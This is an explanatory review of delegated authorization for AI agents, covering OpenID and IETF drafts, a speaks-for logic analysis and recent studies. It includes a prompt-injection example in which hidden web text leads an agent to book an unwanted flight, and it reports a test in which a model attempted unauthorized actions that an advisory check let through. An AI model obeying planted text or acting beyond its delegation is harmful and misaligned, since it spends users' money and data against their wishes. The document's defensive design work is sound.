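*Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), the version for the machine learning conference ICML, adds a section on opposing views to the limitations already listed. One practical problem is that a user may have to sign in repeatedly to authorize the agent at each service, as when setting up a new email program. The agent could avoid this by presenting its delegation token directly, but the service would then have less assurance that the token was still valid. South and colleagues accept some inconvenience so that each service can verify the agent for itself.

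The proposal also raises a privacy concern, because OpenID Providers take part in every login and could track a user's agents across services to build a detailed profile. Providers could give an agent a different pseudonym at each service and collect fewer logs, but this would make the system more complicated. Another option is Verifiable Credentials, a web standard for signed statements that the holder can show directly, revealing only the facts a service needs. These depend less on a central provider, but developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already has, such as renewing and revoking tokens. South and colleagues think combining OpenID Connect with Verifiable Credentials is often the most practical choice.

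They also concede that a language model may mistranslate the user's instructions, or that an attacker may trick it into writing a policy that allows too much. Their safeguards are the user's review and a channel for permission instructions that is separate from ordinary chat. Neither is complete. For example, a reviewer can miss a subtle error, especially in a long policy. Policies also go out of date. A rule that denies access to "financials2023" by name may not cover a folder created for 2024.

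The broadest objection is that the proposed system creates friction. It could slow innovation, and small developers might prefer something simpler and less formal. South and colleagues reply that "perfect should not be the enemy of good" and that even an imperfect system would improve security now and give others something to refine.

That may be right, but neither version of the paper tests it. Both describe a design and argue for it. The paper calls the translation of permissions "relatively straightforward" to implement, and leaves how reliably a model does it to future work. It does not measure how often users would catch the model's mistakes or how much time the extra sign-ins would take.

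### Standards work since the proposal

In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published a report edited by South and written with a large group of co-authors. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends identifying both the user and the agent in a single access token. A field called "sub" identifies the user who delegated the authority, and a field called "act" or "azp" identifies the agent, so a service can record who authorized an action and which agent carried it out. This design does not depend on the user's signature.

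South and colleagues judge that existing OAuth methods work well when one agent uses several tools inside one organization. Chains of agents are harder, because each agent should pass on no more authority than its helper needs. An agent can ask an authorization server for a narrower token for the helper, which keeps control in one place but adds delay. With some newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the agent can narrow the token offline, but there is then no clear way to revoke tokens already passed down the chain. One precaution is to limit how many operations a token allows. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group* page, the group that compiled the report leaves protocol writing to working groups.

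In *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), one of the report's co-authors, proposed a detailed set of token fields. Despite its title, this is one author's proposal, not a foundation standard. The token identifies the agent's model, its provider, the particular running copy and whoever most recently delegated authority to it. It can also list every earlier delegation. The service then checks that it trusts the issuer of each step, that the recipient in one step is the delegator in the next, and that the scope never grows. Signatures on individual steps are optional, and without them the service relies on whoever issued the final token to report the whole history truthfully. At least one other proposal competes with this one, Sharif's (2026) *OpenID Connect Agent Identity Claims for Autonomous AI Agents*, a draft that expires on 27 September 2026.

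The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, also has only drafts on AI agents so far. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes employees of Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta, advises against inventing new protocols where existing ones will do. It treats an agent as a running program that needs its own identifier and short-lived credentials. The language model inside the agent must never have access to those credentials, because prompt injection could make it reveal them. The draft does not cover how to translate a user's task into permissions, which is the problem in the projectAlpha example. The July 2026 version is intended to be informational and expires on 7 January 2027. A separate draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), combines several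 OAuth extensions to cover evidence of user consent and delegation through several agents. It was in its first version in July.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In mid-November, the NIST center responsible, the NCCoE, still described the project as "potential" on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and invited comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's current term for AI.) The center had released a summary of the responses but had not yet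 drafted a project description.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI models to outside tools and data, is already in wide use. It originally had no authentication, but its developers later adopted OAuth 2.1, an updated version of OAuth. According to the Model Context Protocol Blog, the specification of 28 July 2026 strengthened authorization. A stable extension also lets an organization manage its members' access to MCP servers through its identity provider, without a separate OAuth approval for each application. This addresses the objection about repeated sign-ins, at least within organizations, but it also makes the identity provider more central, which worries privacy critics.

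The user's signature has a larger role in payments. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as South describes it, one signed record captures the user's instruction and a second captures approval of the specific purchase. The agent can produce the second record itself if the user authorized the purchase in advance and the purchase meets the stated conditions exactly. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. The alliance announced working groups on agent authentication and payments in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026).

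*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of the field from that same month, found that OAuth handles a single delegation well but that no deployed standard lets a service verify a chain of them. It also cites an industry figure that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys, which do not show which agent made a request.

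## The proposal restated in the logic

Neither version of the 2025 paper cites the 1992 or 1993 paper. The translation below is an independent analysis and does not imply that South and colleagues borrowed from the logic. It is useful because a derivation has to state every assumption a service makes when it accepts a token.

### Booking a flight

Suppose that Alice, a human user, authorizes an AI travel agent, T, to book a flight for at most $400. T finds one for $380 and sends a request to a booking service. Leave the price limit aside for now. Let Kop be the OpenID Provider's key, Ka Alice's key and Kt the agent's key. On the most favorable reading of the proposal, the service receives five signed statements:

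1. Kop says (Ka ⇒ Alice). *Alice's ID token, if it includes her key.*
2. Kop says (Kt ⇒ T). *The Agent-ID token.*
3. Ka says (T|Alice ⇒ T for Alice). *The delegation token.*
4. Kt|Alice says (T|Alice ⇒ T for Alice). *T's acceptance.*
5. Kt|Alice says "book flight 212 for $380". *The request.*

If the service trusts the provider about which key belongs to whom, it can continue:

6. Ka ⇒ Alice, and Kt ⇒ T. *From 1 and 2, given that trust.*
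7. Alice says (T|Alice ⇒ T for Alice). *From 6 and 3, by P8.*
8. Kt|Alice ⇒ T|Alice. *From 6, because quoting is monotonic.*
9. T|Alice says (T|Alice ⇒ T for Alice). *From 8 and 4, by P8.*
10. T|Alice ⇒ T for Alice. *From 7 and 9, by D1 and the handoff rule.*
11. T for Alice says "book flight 212 for $380". *From 8, 10 and 5.*

The service grants the request if its access control list lets "T for Alice" book with her stored card. The list could instead name "ApprovedAgents for Alice", where ApprovedAgents is a group. The service would then refuse an agent outside the group even if Alice's signature was genuine.

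Suppose instead that Alice gives T her password. The service treats whatever arrives over a logged-in session, C, as Alice's own statement, so it assumes C ⇒ Alice. When T sends the booking over C, the service concludes that Alice made the request, and T appears nowhere in the proof. T now speaks for Alice entirely at this service, so it can book a $4,000 flight, cancel her other trips or pass the login to another program. Lampson and colleagues advise handing off full authority only to a recipient that you trust as much as yourself.

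### Whose signature counts

Line 1 assumes more than OpenID Connect provides. The required fields in an ID token identify the provider, the user's account, the intended recipient and the times of issue and expiry. None contains the user's key, although a provider could add one. Without that addition or a separate certificate, the service cannot connect Ka with Alice, so it cannot tell whether she signed the delegation token.

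If the provider issues the delegation token instead of Alice, as in the 2025 paper's appendix, line 3 becomes:

3′. Kop says (Alice says (T|Alice ⇒ T for Alice)). *The provider reports Alice's consent.*

To get from here to line 7, the service must accept the provider's report as true. The simplest way is to assume Kop ⇒ Alice, which lets the provider say anything in her name. Under a narrower assumption, the service would accept only the provider's reports that Alice has delegated to an agent, but the provider could still authorize agents she had never heard of.

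A dishonest provider that vouches for Alice's key can forge a delegation from her by certifying a key of its own as hers and signing with that. It can also log in as Alice at any service that accepts its ID tokens, so those services already trust it to this extent. Alice's signature protects her better against mistakes, because a provider that misrecords her choice cannot produce her signature by accident. The signature also helps in a dispute if the service already knows Alice's key, because a forged delegation then needs a certificate for a new key, and that certificate is evidence against the provider.

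### Does the agent have to accept?

Line 4, the acceptance, has no counterpart in the proposal. Alice registers T and issues the token, and T presents it. Under the 1992 axioms, T's signed request cannot replace the acceptance, because a statement about a flight does not imply one about delegation.

The token format could solve this by having T sign the request together with a digest of the delegation token. The service could then read the signed message as both line 4 and line 5, because a principal that says "s and s′" says each of them. Alternatively, the service could adopt the axiom that Taos used, which makes the delegation valid without a formal acceptance. But T still has to sign its requests. If the token works for anyone who holds it, the service has no statement from Kt and cannot conclude that T was involved.

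Explicit acceptance keeps a delegate from lending its own authority by accident, but the agent in the 2025 proposal may not have any authority of its own to lend. South and colleagues treat the agent, T, as a type of OAuth client whose owner controls all its keys. If Alice is the owner, she can sign as T whenever she likes, so a request from T for Alice proves only that Alice, or software she controls, made it. This is safe unless a service gives approved agents access that it denies their users, because Alice could then get that access by using T's key herself.

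### The price limit

As written, line 10 lets T request anything as T for Alice. To impose the limit, the delegation token has to use the restricted relation "T|Alice speaks for T for Alice regarding S", where S is the set of requests to book one flight for at most $400. The derivation still works if the handoff axiom also applies to restricted delegations. A request to pay $450 is not in S, so it does not count as a request from T for Alice. A statement that some helper X speaks for T for Alice is not in S either, so T cannot appoint X, though it can still relay X's requests.

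However, S limits each request but not the total. T could book ten flights at $400 each, and every request would be in S. The logic cannot express that a permission has been used up, because further statements never cancel a conclusion. Alice could include an order number in S, and the service could agree to fill each order only once, but it would have to keep track of filled orders in its own records, outside the logic.

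### Authorized but unwanted

Suppose Alice asks for a morning flight to Lisbon. While T compares prices, it reads a web page with hidden text telling AI agents to book an overnight flight from a certain reseller for $399. T obeys, and every step of the derivation still holds with the new flight in line 5. The service correctly concludes that T for Alice made the request.

The error is in T's quotation of Alice, who never asked for this flight. Under the delegation, the service is still supposed to act on T's reports. When the attack succeeds, whoever wrote the web page is in effect making requests through T, although nobody delegated anything to them.

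Ordinary programs can also make requests that their users never intended. The 1992 system dealt with this by letting access depend on which program was running. Lampson and colleagues define a program as "something that obeys a specification". A certificate that the digest I speaks for the program name P therefore implies that the code with digest I does what P is supposed to do. In a footnote, they say the formula's resemblance to the relation between an implementation and its specification is no accident.

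A digest of a language model's weights and standing instructions would identify the model just as precisely, but P has no comparable specification to name. Nobody can list the right request for every web page the model might read, or check the weights against a looser description such as "books the flight the user wants". An Agent-ID token can describe the model's capabilities and limitations, but that does not make the model meet a standard. The difference from 1992 is partly one of degree, since someone had to vouch for programs then too. But a reviewer could read an accounting program's code and check whether text in an invoice could change which files the program requested.

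The logic does support South and colleagues' reply that resource limits still constrain a misled agent. Whatever T signs, only requests in S count as requests from T for Alice, so one successful attack of this kind can waste $399 but not $4,000. This protection depends on the booking service enforcing the limit, and South and colleagues list such dependence on third parties among the proposal's weaknesses.

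The limit also does not control what T does with information it has legitimately obtained. If T may read Alice's calendar and search the web, it can put her appointments into a search query, and both requests will be within its scope. Lampson and colleagues explicitly leave this problem out of their model, which covers access to objects but not the later flow of information.

### Formal models of agent delegation

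Some recent work on AI agents does draw on authorization logics. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, define six types of delegation: full, scoped, conditional, limited in the number of times agents can pass it on, limited in time, and dependent on approval by several people. They call full delegation an unconditional "speaks-for" and equate it with impersonation, which fits the case where Alice gives T her password. They base the types on two later systems, SecPAL and Delegation Logic, and do not cite the 1992 or 1993 paper.

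Ibrahim and Li add agents to an organization's existing access rules, which their framework represents as a graph of relations. An agent can use a resource only if a chain of valid delegations leads to it from a person with the relevant permission, and if it has an active session in a scope that includes the resource. They prove that every permission an agent receives meets both conditions and that adding agents leaves people's own permissions unchanged.

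In the proposal's example, a planning agent asks another agent to read a design document that contains an instruction to push the project's code to production. The reading agent cannot push the code, because its delegation covers only documents. The theorem does not guarantee this restriction, because it requires a person with the permission and a chain from that person to the agent, but does not require the chain to cover that permission. The restriction has to come from conditions attached to the delegation or from separate scopes.

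The published model also has a weakness that quoting avoids. A session records the agent but not the user it is working for. If Alice and Bob both delegate to T, and T has a session in the right scope, T can open Alice's document while doing a job for Bob. In the 1992 logic, T would have to quote either Alice or Bob, and the server would grant or refuse the request on that basis. Giving T a separate identity for each user would also solve the problem.

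The framework seems fast enough for practical use. Ibrahim and Li tested it on artificial data modeled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds and at most 32% longer than without agents. The mean time more than doubled in the largest tests, so a minority of checks were much slower.

### Remembering who granted what

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites both the 1993 calculus and the 2025 proposal, and examines what a system has to remember if people can revoke delegations. Suppose an organization lets Agent 1 export data, and Agent 1 passes the permission to Agent 2. The organization may also have given Agent 2 the permission directly. Both agents can export data either way, but if the organization revokes Agent 1's permission, Agent 2 keeps its own only if it had the direct grant. A list of current permissions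 is therefore not enough to decide future requests.

Choi and colleagues prove that the number of such hidden differences can be very large. Suppose the organization grants a permission to agent 1, agent 1 grants it to agent 2, and so on up to agent N. A shortcut is a direct grant from anyone in this chain to someone at least two places further along. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, and none of them changes who can reach whom through the chain. Each can still matter later, because if every other grant to the agent at its end is revoked, that agent can act only if the shortcut exists.

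At least 2^(N(N−1)/2) situations, or about 35 trillion for ten agents, therefore look the same now but can require different decisions later. Telling them apart still takes little storage, because each shortcut needs only one bit. For each permission, that comes to 45 bits for ten agents and about 62 kilobytes for a thousand. Allowing each agent only one direct grantor would reduce the storage further but rule out backup grants.

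To test whether language models could handle such cases, Choi and colleagues built pairs of cases with the same current permissions, revocation and final request but opposite correct answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly.

- **Short extracts.** Four open-weight models received an automatic extract of the history, limited to 256 tokens. Three solved none of 16 pairs and the fourth solved two. When a trusted system also supplied the correct decision, they solved 15 or 16.
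- **Full history.** GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs with the full history and none with the extract. It could not have done better with the extract, which was identical for both cases in each pair.
- **The model's own notes.** Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 read events in batches and updated a memory of up to 1,024 tokens. They solved 57 and 61 of 96 pairs, compared with 94 and 88 when they received an exact record, which would have fitted within the same limit.

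In a separate test, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in 128 episodes when the authorization check was advisory, and all eight took effect. When the check was compulsory, Qwen again attempted eight in 128 episodes, and the check blocked them all. The model's own decisions were no more accurate with the compulsory check.

These are small tests on artificial cases, and newer models may keep better notes. But no model can recover a distinction missing from its input. The results support keeping both the record of delegations and the final decision on each request outside the model.

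### Unsolved problems

A review from November 2026 describes several problems that remain even with a reliable check. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish between writing a policy that captures what the user permits and enforcing that policy faithfully. In their example, a user lets an agent send one summary to one person. The policy records both limits, but the system then issues a credential that says only that the agent may send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would deliver any message to anyone. Zhou and Zhang express the missing requirement as:

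α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it, and E(M(P)) is everything those controls let the agent do. The function α expresses these effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is what the policy allows. The formula requires that the controls permit nothing the policy forbids, but not that the policy match the user's wishes. Booking the unwanted $399 flight is consistent with the formula because Alice's policy allows any flight up to $400.

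Limits on totals are another problem. Suppose a user permits one purchase, and the agent gives two helpers permission to buy one item each. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared allowance from which a helper must reserve an item before buying it. Even then, a purchase may time out, leaving it unclear whether the order went through. Releasing the reservation risks a second purchase, while holding it may block the task. Revoking the agent's permission prevents another attempt but does not cancel the original order. An order number helps if the agent repeats the same request, but an AI agent may change the request or try a different seller, and the services may then not recognize the retry.

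Zhou and Zhang propose guarding against misleading text by recording what each source has the authority to decide. A trusted directory could supply the address of a recipient the user has approved, but a retrieved document could not add a new recipient. In Alice's case, a web page could supply prices but not choose the flight. These roles are hard to track when a model combines several sources into one summary.

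They also argue that limiting an agent's permissions to those its plan requires is not enough, because the plan may be more intrusive than necessary. An agent that could process records locally might instead plan to send them to an outside service, and that plan would require every permission the agent asked for. They suggest first authorizing the agent only to explore, then asking the user to approve any extra access. Tests of such systems would have to cover the permissions granted as well as the agent's actions, since a successful run can leave excessive permissions unused.
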